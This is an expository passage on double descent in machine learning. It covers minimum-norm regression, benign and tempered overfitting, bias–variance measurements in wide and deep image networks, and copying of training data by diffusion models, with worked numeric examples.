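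Belkin and colleagues' main experiment used random features, which are randomly generated wave-shaped functions of an image. These functions stay fixed, and training sets only the weights that combine them. With more features than examples, many sets of weights fit the data exactly, and they chose the set with the smallest sum of squares, called the minimum-norm solution. When they trained on 10,000 MNIST digits, test error first followed the usual U-shaped curve as the number of features grew. At 10,000 features, the model had no predictive ability. With more features, its error fell below the lowest point of the U.

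Belkin and colleagues found a similar curve for small neural networks with all their weights trained. The peak came at about 40,000 parameters for 4,000 digits, because each digit had ten target values to fit. A network of that size has only about 50 hidden units. One reason they give for the peak's late discovery is that experiments miss it if they skip the narrow range of sizes where it occurs. Another is that statisticians who used very flexible models almost always regularised them.

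The peak was known long before. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) cites Vallet, Cailton and Refregier (1989), Opper and colleagues (1990) and Duin (2000). In *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) date the study of learning curves that don't improve steadily to at least 1979.

### The error at every size

Suppose the outcome is a weighted sum of p features plus noise of variance s². The features are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Such features are called isotropic because their variance is the same in every direction. Let r² be the sum of the squared true weights, n the number of training examples, and g = p/n. No model can avoid the error s² that comes from the noise, and the excess risk is the risk minus s². With isotropic features, the excess risk equals the squared distance between the fitted weights and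 the true ones.

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, give the excess risk of the minimum-norm solution when n and p are large:

- for g < 1, s²·g/(1 − g);
- for g > 1, r²·(1 − 1/g) + s²/(g − 1).

Below the threshold, the estimator is ordinary least squares, which is unbiased here, so all the excess risk is variance. Above it, the r² term is squared bias and the s² term is variance. The table gives the values for s² = 1 and r² = 5. Its last column is for ridge regression (weight decay) with the best possible penalty.

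| g = p/n | Squared bias | Variance | Excess risk | Excess risk, best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9.00 | 9.00 | 1.59 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10.00 | 10.45 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 3.50 | 3.11 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 0.25 | 4.25 | 4.19 |

A model that always predicts zero has an excess risk of 5. Near the threshold, the fitted model's excess risk is higher.

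The minimum-norm solution lies in the span of the n training inputs. A random n-dimensional subspace of a p-dimensional space contains, on average, a fraction n/p of the true weights' squared length r². The fit misses the rest, so the bias term is r²(1 − n/p).

These figures come from averaging only over the noise in the labels, with the training inputs held fixed. If we also redraw the inputs, part of the bias in the table becomes variance. At g = 2, bias falls from 2.5 to 1.25 and variance rises from 1 to 2.25, so the total is still 3.5.

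### Why the variance explodes

In a small example of this mechanism, two features each have a true weight of 1, and the two training inputs are (1, 0) and (1, 0.1). The correct outputs are 1 and 1.1, but noise raises the second label to 1.6. The only weights that fit both labels exactly are 1 and 6, because the labels differ by 0.6 while the second feature differs by only 0.1. The excess risk is (6 − 1)² = 25.

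If we add a third feature that has no effect on the outcome and is 0 in the first input and 1 in the second, many sets of weights fit the labels. The smallest is about (1, 0.06, 0.59), and the excess risk drops to about 1.24. The useless feature absorbs most of the noise and adds only a modest error, but the model also loses nearly all of the second feature's real effect. The model therefore has lower variance but higher bias.

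Near the threshold, large problems have many inputs like (1, 0.1), which differ only slightly from combinations of the others. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, analyses the effect of adding examples one at a time. After n examples, the part of a new input that lies outside the span of the earlier ones has a squared length of about p − n. To match the new label, the fit must change the weights along this part, and the shorter the part, the larger the change. With variance measured in units of s², each new example multiplies one plus the variance by about 1 + 1/(p − n). Multiplying these factors together gives a variance of about n/(p − n), which is the 1/(g − 1) in the formula. With 1,000 features, this is 1 after 500 examples, 9 after 900 and 99 after 990.

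Once there are more examples than features, no set of weights can fit all the labels. Least squares then averages over the noise, and the variance falls.

More data can therefore make this model worse. With 1,000 features, the rows of the table from bottom to top correspond to about 200, 500, 909, 1,111 and 2,000 examples. Going from 500 examples to 909 triples the excess risk. Every example comes from the same distribution and the model has the right form, so the increase is not a sign of distribution shift or bad data.

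### When the larger model wins

The squared length of the fitted weights falls from about 14.5 at g = 1.1 to 3.5 at g = 2 and 1.25 at g = 5, so Wilson's clue is correct for this model. But the true squared length is 5, so the weights at g = 5 are much too small. Above the threshold, the excess risk reaches its minimum of 3.47 at g = 1.81 and then climbs towards 5. Below the threshold, it can be as low as we like, given enough data per feature, so in this setting the second descent never reaches a lower risk than the first.

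This setting is unfavourable to large models because every feature matters at every model size. Increasing g adds weights to estimate from the same data without expanding what the model can express. In practice, however, people add features because the current ones leave out relevant information.

Hastie and colleagues model this by assuming that the observed features miss a share (1 + g)^(−a) of the signal. The missing part acts as extra noise, which shrinks as the model grows. For a = 2 and the same r² and s² as before, the lowest excess risk below the threshold is about 4.6, near g = 0.2. The lowest above the threshold is about 4.1, near g = 2.7, so the larger model predicts better. For a = 5, a few features already capture most of the signal. The lowest excess risk below the threshold is then about 2.2, and the lowest above it is about 3.5, so the smaller model predicts better.

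In another example, the outcome depends on a few hidden quantities, and each feature is a noisy measurement of them. Large models do best here because every additional feature helps to average out the measurement noise. Once there are more features than data points, the error falls steadily as features are added and is lowest when their number is unlimited. Photographs may be closer to this case than to isotropic features, since nearby pixels record similar information, but this is an analogy, not a theorem about images.

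### Fitting noise without harm

Benign overfitting means fitting noisy training data exactly while still predicting new data well. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2020), Bartlett, Long and colleagues worked out when this happens. The number of directions in feature space with strong variation must be small compared with n, the number of training examples. The remaining directions must be far more numerous than n, each with little variance, and no small group of them may dominate their combined variance. That combined variance must also be small compared with n times the variance of a strong direction.

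Suppose there are 1,000 examples and ten strong features of variance 1, which carry all the signal. Add 100,000 weak features with a variance of 0.0001 each. The minimum-norm solution fits every label exactly, and its error has three sources:

- The weak features act on the strong ones like a ridge penalty of 100,000 × 0.0001 = 10. This is small beside 1,000 examples, so it causes very little bias.
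- Estimating ten strong weights from 1,000 examples adds about 10/1,000 = 0.01 times s².
- The weights on the weak features store the noise. On a new input, those features take fresh values almost unrelated to the old ones, and their contributions largely cancel. They add about 1,000/100,000 = 0.01 times s².

The total excess risk is about 2% of the noise variance, although the training error is zero.

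The stored noise is harmless only because the weak features vary so little in the training distribution. If their variance is 0.01 in deployment instead of 0.0001, the noise contributes about s² instead of 0.01 s². This is a covariate shift, so a test on held-out data from the training distribution would not have revealed the problem. A model that used only the ten strong features would be unaffected.

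*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies overfitting by what happens to the excess risk as the training set grows without limit. Overfitting is benign if the excess risk goes to zero, tempered if it settles at a positive value, and catastrophic if it grows without bound. Copying the label of the nearest training example is tempered, because the prediction always includes the noise of one label. In isotropic regression, if n and p grow together, overfitting is tempered at g = 2 and catastrophic at g = 1. Mallinar and colleagues argue that overfitting is typically tempered in neural networks trained to fit noisy labels. This agrees with the experiments on partly random labels, in which test error rose steadily with the share of wrong labels.

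### A penalty that removes the peak

All of the unpenalised results above require the model to fit the training data as closely as it can. A weight-decay penalty of strength λ relaxes this. For isotropic features, Nakkiran and colleagues show that the best penalty is

λ = p·s²/r².

With 1,000 features, s² = 1 and r² = 5, this rule gives λ = 200 for any number of examples. For the earlier example with four observations, it gives λ = 4/2² = 1, which was the best-performing penalty there.

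As the last column of the table shows, the best penalty cuts the excess risk from 10.45 to 1.98 at g = 1.1 but makes hardly any difference at g = 5. The excess risk now falls at every step as examples are added for a fixed set of features (reading the column from bottom to top).

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of features and examples if the inputs are isotropic and Gaussian and the true relation is linear. With the best penalty, the expected excess risk is the average of a sum of p terms, one for each direction. Each term is s²/(d² + λ), where d² measures how much the training inputs vary along that direction. If we list the d² values in order of size, adding an example cannot reduce any of them, so no term can increase. They also prove that when the model's input is a random projection of the full input, a larger model is never worse with the best penalty.

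They also construct a case in which more data increases test error even with the best ridge penalty, using non-Gaussian inputs and noise whose size depends on the input. So their theorems do not cover every dataset. But in their experiments, tuned penalties also removed the non-monotonic behaviour in random-feature classifiers and convolutional networks.

r² and s² are not known in advance, but λ can be chosen without them. For isotropic features, Hastie and colleagues prove that choosing λ by leave-one-out cross-validation does as well as the best λ when the sample is large. Tuning can also reverse the advice about model size. In the example with a = 2, ridge regression with the best penalty has its lowest excess risk, about 3.2, near g = 1, where the unpenalised error is infinite. In the example with hidden quantities, however, the best penalty for a very large model is close to zero, because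 the noise in the features already regularises the model.

The peak thus comes from fitting with too little regularisation, not from having as many parameters as examples. A practitioner who tunes a penalty on held-out data may never see it.

### Two ways of adding parameters

In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) object to the horizontal axis of the double-descent plots. They reran Belkin and colleagues' experiments on decision trees, boosting and random features, and argue that in each, the method of adding parameters changes at the point where the second descent begins.

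This is easiest to see with trees. A decision tree sorts inputs into groups, called leaves, by a series of yes-or-no questions, and predicts the average label in each leaf. Belkin and colleagues first gave a single tree more and more leaves. A tree cannot have more leaves than training examples, so to add more parameters they averaged more and more full-sized trees. The left part of the plot therefore shows the effect of growing one tree, and the right part the effect of averaging many.

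Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately. When they added leaves with the number of trees fixed, test error followed a U or levelled off. It fell and then levelled off when they added trees with the number of leaves fixed. Neither curve had a second descent. When they switched from adding leaves to adding trees at an earlier point, the peak moved or disappeared.

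Boosting builds a sequence of small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the ones before it. Belkin and colleagues added trees to the sequence until the training error was almost zero, then averaged several independent sequences. Curth and colleagues again found that neither adding trees to a sequence nor averaging more sequences produces a double descent on its own.

Random-feature regression is harder to decompose, because the number of features seems to be the only quantity that can increase. Curth and colleagues prove that once there are more features than the n training examples, the minimum-norm solution is equivalent to a two-step procedure. It first combines all the features into n new ones, using the inputs but not the labels, and then fits n weights by ordinary least squares. Each added feature gives the model another weight to fit until there are n features. After that, the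 number of fitted weights stays at n, and additional features only improve the n combinations.

The combinations are principal components, which are the directions in which the features vary most. Curth and colleagues separated the two effects by fitting fewer than n components and varying how many features they built them from. Error fell and then rose as they fitted more components, but it fell steadily when they kept the number of components fixed and added features. By switching between adding components and adding features, they could choose where the peak appeared or produce several peaks. A second descent could occur in models that never fit their training data exactly, so interpolation is not its cause.

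### Counting the parameters a model uses

Instead of the raw count, they use an effective number of parameters, which measures how much freedom a fitted model uses. It applies to any method whose prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, including all three methods here. To calculate it, they sum the squares of the weights on the labels for each input, average these sums over a set of inputs, and multiply by n.

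A nearest-neighbour rule that averages k labels gives each a weight of 1/k. The squared weights sum to 1/k, so the rule has n/k effective parameters. For ordinary linear regression, the effective number of parameters, averaged over the training inputs, equals the raw count p.

Curth and colleagues average over unseen inputs instead. This choice is essential because a model that fits its training data exactly puts all its weight on the matching label at each training input, so it always has n effective parameters on those inputs. On new inputs, it can spread its weight over many labels. In all three experiments, the effective number of parameters on new inputs rose up to the switch and did not rise after it. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against this number, the double descent curves became U-shaped.

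The isotropic example shows how the folding works. If label noise has the same variance everywhere, the sum of squared label weights times s² is the variance of the prediction. With s² = 1, the effective number of parameters on new inputs is therefore n times the variance column of the table. With 1,000 examples, it is 1,000 at g = 0.5, about 10,000 at g = 1.1, 1,000 at g = 2 and 250 at g = 5. By this measure, the model with 5,000 weights is the simplest of the four. Writing V for the variance, the excess risk above the threshold is

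5/(1 + V) + V,

which is a textbook U with its lowest point at V = 1.24. Large V means low bias and high variance, and small V means the reverse.

This supports their case, but the new axis is itself a measure of variance, so plotting error against the effective number amounts to plotting bias plus variance against variance. The models at g = 0.5 and g = 2 have the same effective number but excess risks of 1 and 3.5, so they lie on different curves, and we cannot choose between them from that number alone. Curth and colleagues find the same in their experiments, where adding trees or features shifts the whole U downwards.

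The peak is still real, and anyone who adds features to an unpenalised minimum-norm regression will see the error rise near p = n. But the argument does refute the use of the raw parameter count as a measure of complexity, which Belkin and colleagues relied on when they claimed that the classical U is only half of the error curve. The argument also fits Wilson's position that a model can be very flexible and still be biased towards simple solutions.

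### From linear models to networks

Curth and colleagues restrict their conclusion to non-neural methods and leave open whether neural networks also combine several ways of adding complexity. A neural network changes its features during training, so it does more than fit weights to a fixed set of features. Hastie and colleagues note that their linear formulas carry over to neural networks only under "lazy" training, in which a very large network's weights barely move from their starting values.

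Evidence also suggests that the peak in networks has partly different causes. In *Triple descent and the Two Kinds of Overfitting*, d'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli (2020) separated the number of input features from the number of parameters, which are equal in linear regression. On noisy data, their networks could show two peaks as the training set grew, one when the number of examples matched the number of input features and another when it matched the number of parameters.

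Their analysis of random-feature models explains the difference. The peak at the number of inputs comes only from fitting noise in the labels, as in linear regression. The peak at the number of parameters also reflects the random starting weights, and it remains when the labels have no noise. Regularisation, or averaging models with different starting weights, can suppress the second peak but has little effect on the first.

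Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, study the peak in deep networks directly. Their loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct label. This is also the length of the code that the model would need to record the label, which is the link to compression. They prove that a trained model's excess loss is at most the sum of four terms:

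- the difference between the model's excess loss on the real data source and on the closest source that the model class can represent;
- the unavoidable cost of not knowing the right parameters in advance;
- the extra cost of choosing a poor prior distribution over the parameters;
- the gap between using the single best-fitting model and averaging the predictions of all models, weighted by how plausible the prior and the data make them.

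The unavoidable error term can only grow with the model class, so it cannot explain why error falls again. Cheng and Spiegel suspect that the explanation lies in the gap between one model and the average over models. To test this, they trained convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 with all labels random. The first term is then zero, because a network can represent the true source by giving every class a probability of one in ten. They compared ordinary training with an approximate average, obtained from eight runs that add random noise to each training step so that the weights keep moving among plausible values.

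At a width near the peak, ordinary networks had a loss of 8.66, while the average had a loss of 2.30, the same as uniform guessing. With 20% of labels random, the ordinary networks again had a peak, but the average had no pronounced peak. The ordinary networks made confident errors that differed between runs.

The isotropic example has an exact counterpart, measured in squared error. If the weights have independent Gaussian priors with variance r²/p, the averaged prediction is that of ridge regression with the best penalty. The gap is therefore the difference between the table's last two columns. It is 0.26 at g = 0.5, 8.47 at g = 1.1 and 0.06 at g = 5, so it accounts for the whole peak.

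The evidence is weaker for deep networks. Cheng and Spiegel prove an upper bound but do not show that it is tight, and they do not estimate the other terms in their network experiments. Their average is approximate, and they did not test the largest modern architectures. They also repeat the random-forest experiment with the axis that switches from leaves to trees. Curth and colleagues' objection applies to that experiment but not to the network experiments, in which only the width changes.

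## Image networks made wider and wider

The regression formulas describe models whose features stay fixed, but a neural network learns its features as it trains. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) looked for an error peak as they varied the width of ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network with 18 layers. Width is the number of filters in each layer. They trained each network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs, or passes through the data, after giving 15% of the training images a random wrong label.

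As the networks widened, test error fell, rose to a peak at about the width just large enough to fit every training label, and then fell again. The widest network tested was the standard ResNet-18, which is past the peak, so people who train only the usual size would never see the error rise and fall again.

With correct labels on CIFAR-10, test error levelled off near the threshold rather than peaking. Even with unaltered labels, it peaked on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, and on a translation task for transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

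### The peak over training time and sample size

The peak moved to wider networks whenever more wrong labels, data augmentation or more examples made the training set harder to fit. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore replaced the parameter count with what they call effective model complexity, the largest number of examples on which a training procedure still reaches, on average, a training error close to zero. Unlike VC dimension, it depends on the labels and on how long training lasts.

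"Deep Double Descent" defines a training procedure's effective model complexity as the largest number of examples it can fit, on average, with close to zero training error. The paper conjectures that raising this complexity lowers test error when it is well below or well above the actual number of training examples, and may raise test error when the two are close. The conjecture is informal, because the paper sets "close to zero" at 10% by rule of thumb and cannot yet specify how wide the range is in which test error may rise.

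A peak can therefore appear during a single training run, because longer training lets a network fit more examples. In wide networks trained on noisy labels, test error fell, rose as the network approached a perfect fit, and fell again. In networks of medium width, it followed the classical U, so stopping early was best. In the narrowest networks, it kept falling. In some runs with 10% wrong labels, the final error was lower than the first minimum, so a rising test error is not always a reason to stop.

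As in linear regression, more data can hurt, because extra examples push the peak towards larger models. Increasing the training set from 4,000 to 18,000 sentences made some transformers translate worse. Four times as much data did not improve an image network at some widths. When Nakkiran and colleagues stopped training at the best moment, they saw no case in which more data hurt.

They suspect the same cause as in linear regression, where a model at the threshold can fit noisy labels in only one way and a larger model can fit them in many. As evidence, they classified each test image by a vote of five networks. Voting reduced the error most near the threshold, which suggests that the peak is mostly variance.

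### Measuring the two terms by retraining

To measure bias and variance directly, researchers train the same network many times on different samples. Neal and colleagues did this in 2018 for networks with one hidden layer and no explicit regularisation. For each width, they made 50 training sets by drawing examples with replacement from the original set. Both bias and variance fell as the networks widened on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers.

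The result held with only 100 training digits, but Neal and colleagues had to tune the learning rate separately for each width. With one rate for all widths, bias no longer fell steadily.

They also trained networks from ten different sets of random starting weights on each of ten training sets, to separate the variance due to the starting weights from the variance due to the training sample. The share due to the starting weights shrank with width once the networks were overparameterised. The share due to the training sample rose slowly and then levelled off. Total variance therefore fell because wide networks depended less on their starting weights.

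When two training sets are drawn with replacement from the same images, about 40% of those images appear in both, which probably makes the resulting networks more alike than networks trained on fresh samples would be. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, avoided this overlap by splitting the CIFAR-10 training set into two halves of 25,000 images and training a ResNet-34 on each half. Repeating this for three random splits gave six networks per width. The first layer had between 2 and 64 filters, compared with 16 in the usual version.

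They estimate variance from how far the two networks disagree. Suppose that, for a picture of a cat, one network gives probabilities of 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for dog, and the other gives 0.5 for each. Their squared errors are 0.02 and 0.50, which average 0.26. The squared distance between the two predictions is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. For independent predictions, this distance is on average twice the variance, so the estimated variance is 0.16. Subtracting it from 0.26 leaves a squared bias of 0.10.

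Comparing the label with the average of the two predictions would instead give 0.18, which is too high because an average of two networks still contains half of the variance. The subtraction counts any unavoidable label noise as bias, because each test image has only one label.

Bias fell steadily with width, while variance rose and then fell. Since bias was the larger term, total error fell throughout. When Yang and colleagues repeated the estimates on two separate parts of the data, the results differed by 0.6% for bias and 3% for variance. They found the same patterns in bias and variance for other architectures and for MNIST, CIFAR-100 and a set of clothing images. *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* (2021) reports the same patterns for two more families of convolutional networks, Wide-ResNets and DenseNets.

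These findings are compatible with those of Neal and colleagues, who focused on wide networks. Neal's 2019 thesis, *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, mentions an early hump in variance in some of the graphs.

### Three shapes from two curves

Total error can take several shapes when bias falls while variance rises and then falls. The numbers in this table are invented and in arbitrary units. The last two columns keep the bias the same and multiply the variance by 4 and by 10.

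| Width | Squared bias | Variance | Total | Total, variance × 4 | Total, variance × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 2 | 62 | 68 | 80 |
| 2 | 40 | 6 | 46 | 64 | 100 |
| 4 | 30 | 10 | 40 | 70 | 130 |
| 8 | 24 | 7 | 31 | 52 | 94 |
| 16 | 20 | 4 | 24 | 36 | 60 |

The first total falls steadily, the second has a double descent, and the third has a single hump. Error rises from one width to the next only if variance grows by more than bias shrinks. Bias falls by 20 at the first step and by 10 at the second, while variance grows by 4 at each. Multiplying the variance by a factor between 2.5 and 5 therefore gives double descent. A smaller factor gives a steady fall, and a larger one gives a single hump. Beyond the peak of the variance curve, bias and variance both fall, so total error falls too, whatever the factor.

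Yang and colleagues observed all three shapes. With correct labels and squared error, total error usually fell steadily as the networks widened. Wrong labels increased the variance, and enough of them produced a double descent. This explains why experimenters usually have to add label noise to see the peak on CIFAR-10. The single hump appeared when they trained on 10,000 images with the logarithmic loss that most classifiers use, and split that loss into bias and variance. Their estimates for this loss are less accurate because the method overstates bias and understates variance.

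Nakkiran and colleagues doubt that the peak requires randomness in the labels. If a fixed rule produced the wrong labels but was too intricate for the network to learn, the labels would contain no noise, yet the network would behave as it does with random ones. On this view, the peak appears when the true pattern is hard for the network to express, which would also explain the peak on CIFAR-100 with its original labels.

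### A source of variance that is not the data

Yang and colleagues derived the variance hump exactly in a simple linear network. The input has d numbers, and the outcome is an exact weighted sum of them. The first layer mixes the inputs into p fixed random combinations, and training fits one weight to each combination. Suppose the training data are unlimited and the weight-decay penalty is negligible. Let q = p/d, with q at most 1, and scale the problem so that always predicting zero gives an error of 1.

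The network can represent only the part of the true relation that lies within its p random combinations. On average it captures a fraction q, so its error is 1 − q. The average prediction over many random first layers is q times the truth, which gives a squared bias of (1 − q)². The variance is what remains:

(1 − q) − (1 − q)² = q(1 − q).

This is zero at q = 0 and q = 1, and highest at q = ½. Very narrow networks agree with each other because they all capture almost none of the relation, and wide ones because they all capture almost all of it. Networks of intermediate width disagree because those with different starting weights capture different parts of the relation.

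None of the variance here comes from the training sample, and the hump is unrelated to the interpolation threshold. Total error falls linearly as the network widens, so a hump in variance is more general than a peak in error. But Yang and colleagues call the hump in real networks the main mystery. They conjecture that regularisation brings the variance down once a model becomes more complex than its data.

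### Deeper networks and corrupted images

Making a network deeper has a different effect from making it wider. Yang and colleagues compared ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers and found that bias fell with depth while variance rose. Variance rose by only about 0.01, less than bias fell, so deeper networks usually had lower total error. At large widths the 50-layer network had slightly more bias than the others, which they attribute to difficulty in training it. They suggest that if the trend continues, adding layers may eventually raise variance more than it lowers bias.

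They also tested their trained ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark that applies 15 kinds of corruption to the test images, including random noise, blur and weather effects. The correct labels stay the same, so this is a covariate shift. Bias and variance both rose, but most of the added error was bias. Networks trained on separate halves of the data made mostly the same mistakes on the corrupted images, so averaging their predictions would remove only the smaller part of the loss.

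That bias was measured in networks trained without such corruptions, and training on corrupted copies might reduce it. The experiment covers one small dataset with artificial corruptions, so it does not establish that every shift increases error mainly by increasing bias. Deeper networks had lower bias and higher variance on the corrupted images too, and Yang and colleagues suggest that depth may help against this kind of shift.

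Chen, Lukasik and colleagues (2023), in *It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off*, measured bias and variance separately for each test image. In large networks, squared bias was roughly equal to variance on correctly classified images and usually larger than variance on misclassified ones. They found this pattern in several architectures on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but it was weaker in small networks. The result matters for anyone who uses disagreement between networks as a warning of error.

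Chen and colleagues prove that squared bias and variance are approximately equal if the networks are well calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities match the actual frequencies of the labels. If 80% of the networks answer "cat" for each image in a group and 20% answer "dog", all with complete confidence, the variance is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. The squared bias, averaged over the group, is also 0.32 if 80% of the images really are cats. If the networks split the same way over a group of blurred images, but only half of these are cats, the variance is still 0.32 while the squared bias rises to 0.68. The networks' disagreement would then badly understate their error on the blurred images, even though it was a good guide to error on familiar ones.

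### What became of the trade-off

In his thesis, Neal asks textbook authors to stop presenting the bias–variance trade-off as universal. The measurements justify this, because widening a network far enough can lower both its bias and its variance. Variance therefore does not have to grow with model size. The bias–variance decomposition still holds for every network here, whatever its size, because it is an identity.

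Neural networks are still partly subject to the trade-off. Adding depth lowered bias but raised variance, as did adding width to very narrow networks. In the experiments of Neal and colleagues, the variance due to sampling, which was the classical concern, stopped growing but never fell. Total variance fell with width partly because they also counted the variance from random starting weights, which the original theory did not consider.

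Comparisons of variance also depend on when training stops. *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations* (2023) describes an experiment with eight convolutional networks at each width, trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights. The wider networks had lower bias but higher variance, because they learned faster and had learned more by the time they were compared. At equal training accuracy, the wider networks had lower variance too.

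### How often the peak matters

In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue that practitioners rarely encounter double descent. They point out that studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size generally do not find it. They attribute this to practitioners regularising their models, both deliberately and through habits such as early stopping. They still think double descent is useful for testing broad theories, and credit it with prompting researchers to reconsider memorisation and the bias-variance trade-off.

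Earlier experiments support much of this. Nakkiran and colleagues found that double descent mostly disappeared when they stopped training each network at its best point, though it persisted for ResNets on CIFAR-100 with the original labels. Liu and Flanigan (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Optimization in Double Descent*, found that the peak appears only if the optimiser reaches a very low training loss. Near the threshold, the data vary so little in some directions that gradient descent takes a very long time to fit them. Low learning rates and large batches could therefore remove the peak without an added penalty.

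Training ten times longer brought the peak back. Models that showed the peak had usually trained 200 to 400 times longer than they needed to reach zero training error. Liu and Flanigan conclude that double descent is unlikely to be a problem in practice, although they tested only random-feature models and two-layer networks.

Some regularisation is not always enough to prevent double descent. Yang and colleagues used a standard amount of weight decay and still saw double descent with noisy labels. Yilmaz and Heckel (2022), in *Regularization-wise double descent*, found that test error can also fall, rise and fall again as the penalty changes. They saw this in a five-layer convolutional network and in ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with wrong labels and on CIFAR-100 without them. Someone who strengthens the penalty step by step and stops at the first minimum could miss a better setting. In a two-layer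 network, Yilmaz and Heckel removed the double descent by giving each layer its own penalty.

In *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data*, Vigl and Heinrich (2025) have since found the peak in a new field. They trained transformers on 40,000 simulated jets, sprays of particles from a collision, to predict each jet's momentum. Error fell a second time as either width or training time increased, but never below its first minimum.

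In another task, Vigl and Heinrich classified collision events and kept the version of each network that did best during training. With 3,000 events, this form of early stopping removed the peak, and larger networks were always better. With 150,000 events, a peak remained, and networks well beyond it, with up to a billion parameters, clearly beat the small ones. The networks in the two experiments also differed in depth (3 and 16 layers), so dataset size may not be the only reason for the difference. They used no weight decay and chose the stopping point on the test set, which inflates the scores somewhat. Even so, the result shows that early stopping does not always remove the peak.

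The absence of a peak in studies of language models may have a simpler cause than regularisation. As Wilson notes, many of these models are not overparameterised, and a model trained on each passage only once has little opportunity to memorise it. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) distinguishes such single-pass training from training on repeated data. When data are repeated, networks can overfit, and wider ones do not always perform better.

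## Image generators and language models trained repeatedly on the same data

Image generators train on the same pictures thousands of times. Language models have mostly trained on each text once, but new text is running short and developers have begun to repeat existing text. Large networks can overfit badly with this much repetition, and whether a larger network does better than a smaller one depends on regularisation.

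### Removing noise as a regression problem

Diffusion models, a leading type of image generator, start from random noise and remove it in many small steps until a picture remains. To train one, developers take a picture x, shrink its pixel values slightly and add noise:

y = e^(−t)·x + √(1 − e^(−2t))·ξ.

Here ξ is Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every pixel, and t sets its strength. Training is a regression problem in which the network predicts ξ from y and t, and the loss is the squared error.

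The best prediction of the noise ξ is its average over all the pictures that could have produced y, each weighted by how probable it is. Removing the predicted noise gives the best guess at the original picture. This guess depends on which pictures the average includes. Averaging over every picture the source might produce minimises the risk, while averaging over only the pictures in the training set minimises the training error.

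Suppose each picture is a single pixel whose brightness follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the training set has two pictures, with brightness 0 and 1. At t = 0.01 the noise has a standard deviation of 0.14. If the noisy brightness y is 0.6, the best guess of the original brightness under the source distribution is 0.59, because noise this weak is unlikely to have moved the brightness far. Under the training set, the best guess is 0.995, because the original can only be 0 or 1, and 1 is about 190 times as likely as 0 to have produced 0.6.

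A generator that follows the training-set rule turns any starting noise into a copy of a training picture. The two rules would agree if the training set were large enough, but the size required grows exponentially with the number of pixels, as Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*.

### Larger networks copy more

Urfin and colleagues asked why diffusion models copy their training data when other large regression models can fit noise without harm. They trained U-Nets, convolutional networks that shrink an image and then enlarge it again, on n grey 32-by-32-pixel faces from the CelebA collection, with n ranging from 512 to 8,192. The networks had between 29,000 and 240 million parameters. The researchers paired each face with m fixed noise draws and trained for two million steps.

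As the networks grew, test loss fell, rose to a peak and fell again, but it settled above its first minimum. The peak came roughly where the number of parameters equalled the number of values to fit, which is n × m × 1,024 for n images of this size with m draws each. With 2,048 faces and eight draws each, that is about 17 million parameters.

They also derived the test loss of a random-features model, in which training sets one weight per feature for each output pixel. The loss starts to rise when the number of features is near n, whatever the value of m, and peaks near n × m. More noise draws per picture therefore move the peak to a larger number of features but don't change where overfitting starts. With one draw per picture, the problem is ordinary regression and the loss after the peak falls below its first minimum, but with two draws the overfitting is already harmful.

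A denoiser can be tested on fresh noise added either to new pictures or to the training pictures. Many settings of a large network's weights fit all the noisy training examples, and training tends to find one that also handles fresh noise on the same pictures. This implicit regularisation makes overfitting benign in ordinary regression, but it brings a denoiser closer to the training-set rule. In the experiments, the error on training pictures with fresh noise became very small in large networks, while the error on new pictures stayed high.

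To separate bias from variance, Urfin and colleagues trained ten U-Nets of each size on separate sets of faces. Variance fell after the peak, as it does in image classifiers. Bias started to grow before the peak. It levelled off at a high value in the random-features model, while in the U-Nets it peaked and then levelled off. Because the exact best prediction for faces is unknown, the U-Net estimates of bias include a constant error, so only their changes with size are informative.

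The one-pixel example has both variance and bias. Another training set would have a different picture nearest to 0.6, which is a source of variance. Brightness values closer to 0 are more common, so the nearest training picture lies below 0.6 more often than above it. Averaging over many training sets does not remove the resulting error, so it counts as bias. Extra parameters cannot reduce this bias, because it comes from the training objective and not from a lack of capacity.

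Standard diffusion models use about 2,000 noise draws per picture. For CIFAR-10, where each colour picture has 3,072 values, the same product would put the peak at about 300 billion parameters. Urfin and colleagues do not expect the product to give the right peak for every network, but they conclude that practical models are well below the peak, at sizes where test loss is already rising. Anyone enlarging such a model without regularising it would see only the classical U-shaped curve.

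### Stopping before the copying starts

Early stopping is a better remedy than choosing a smaller network. When Urfin and colleagues stopped each U-Net at the step with the lowest test loss, the peak disappeared and test loss fell steadily as network size increased. Large networks stopped early beat every fully trained network below the interpolation threshold. In the random-features model, tuning a ridge penalty for each size had the same effect, as it does in linear regression.

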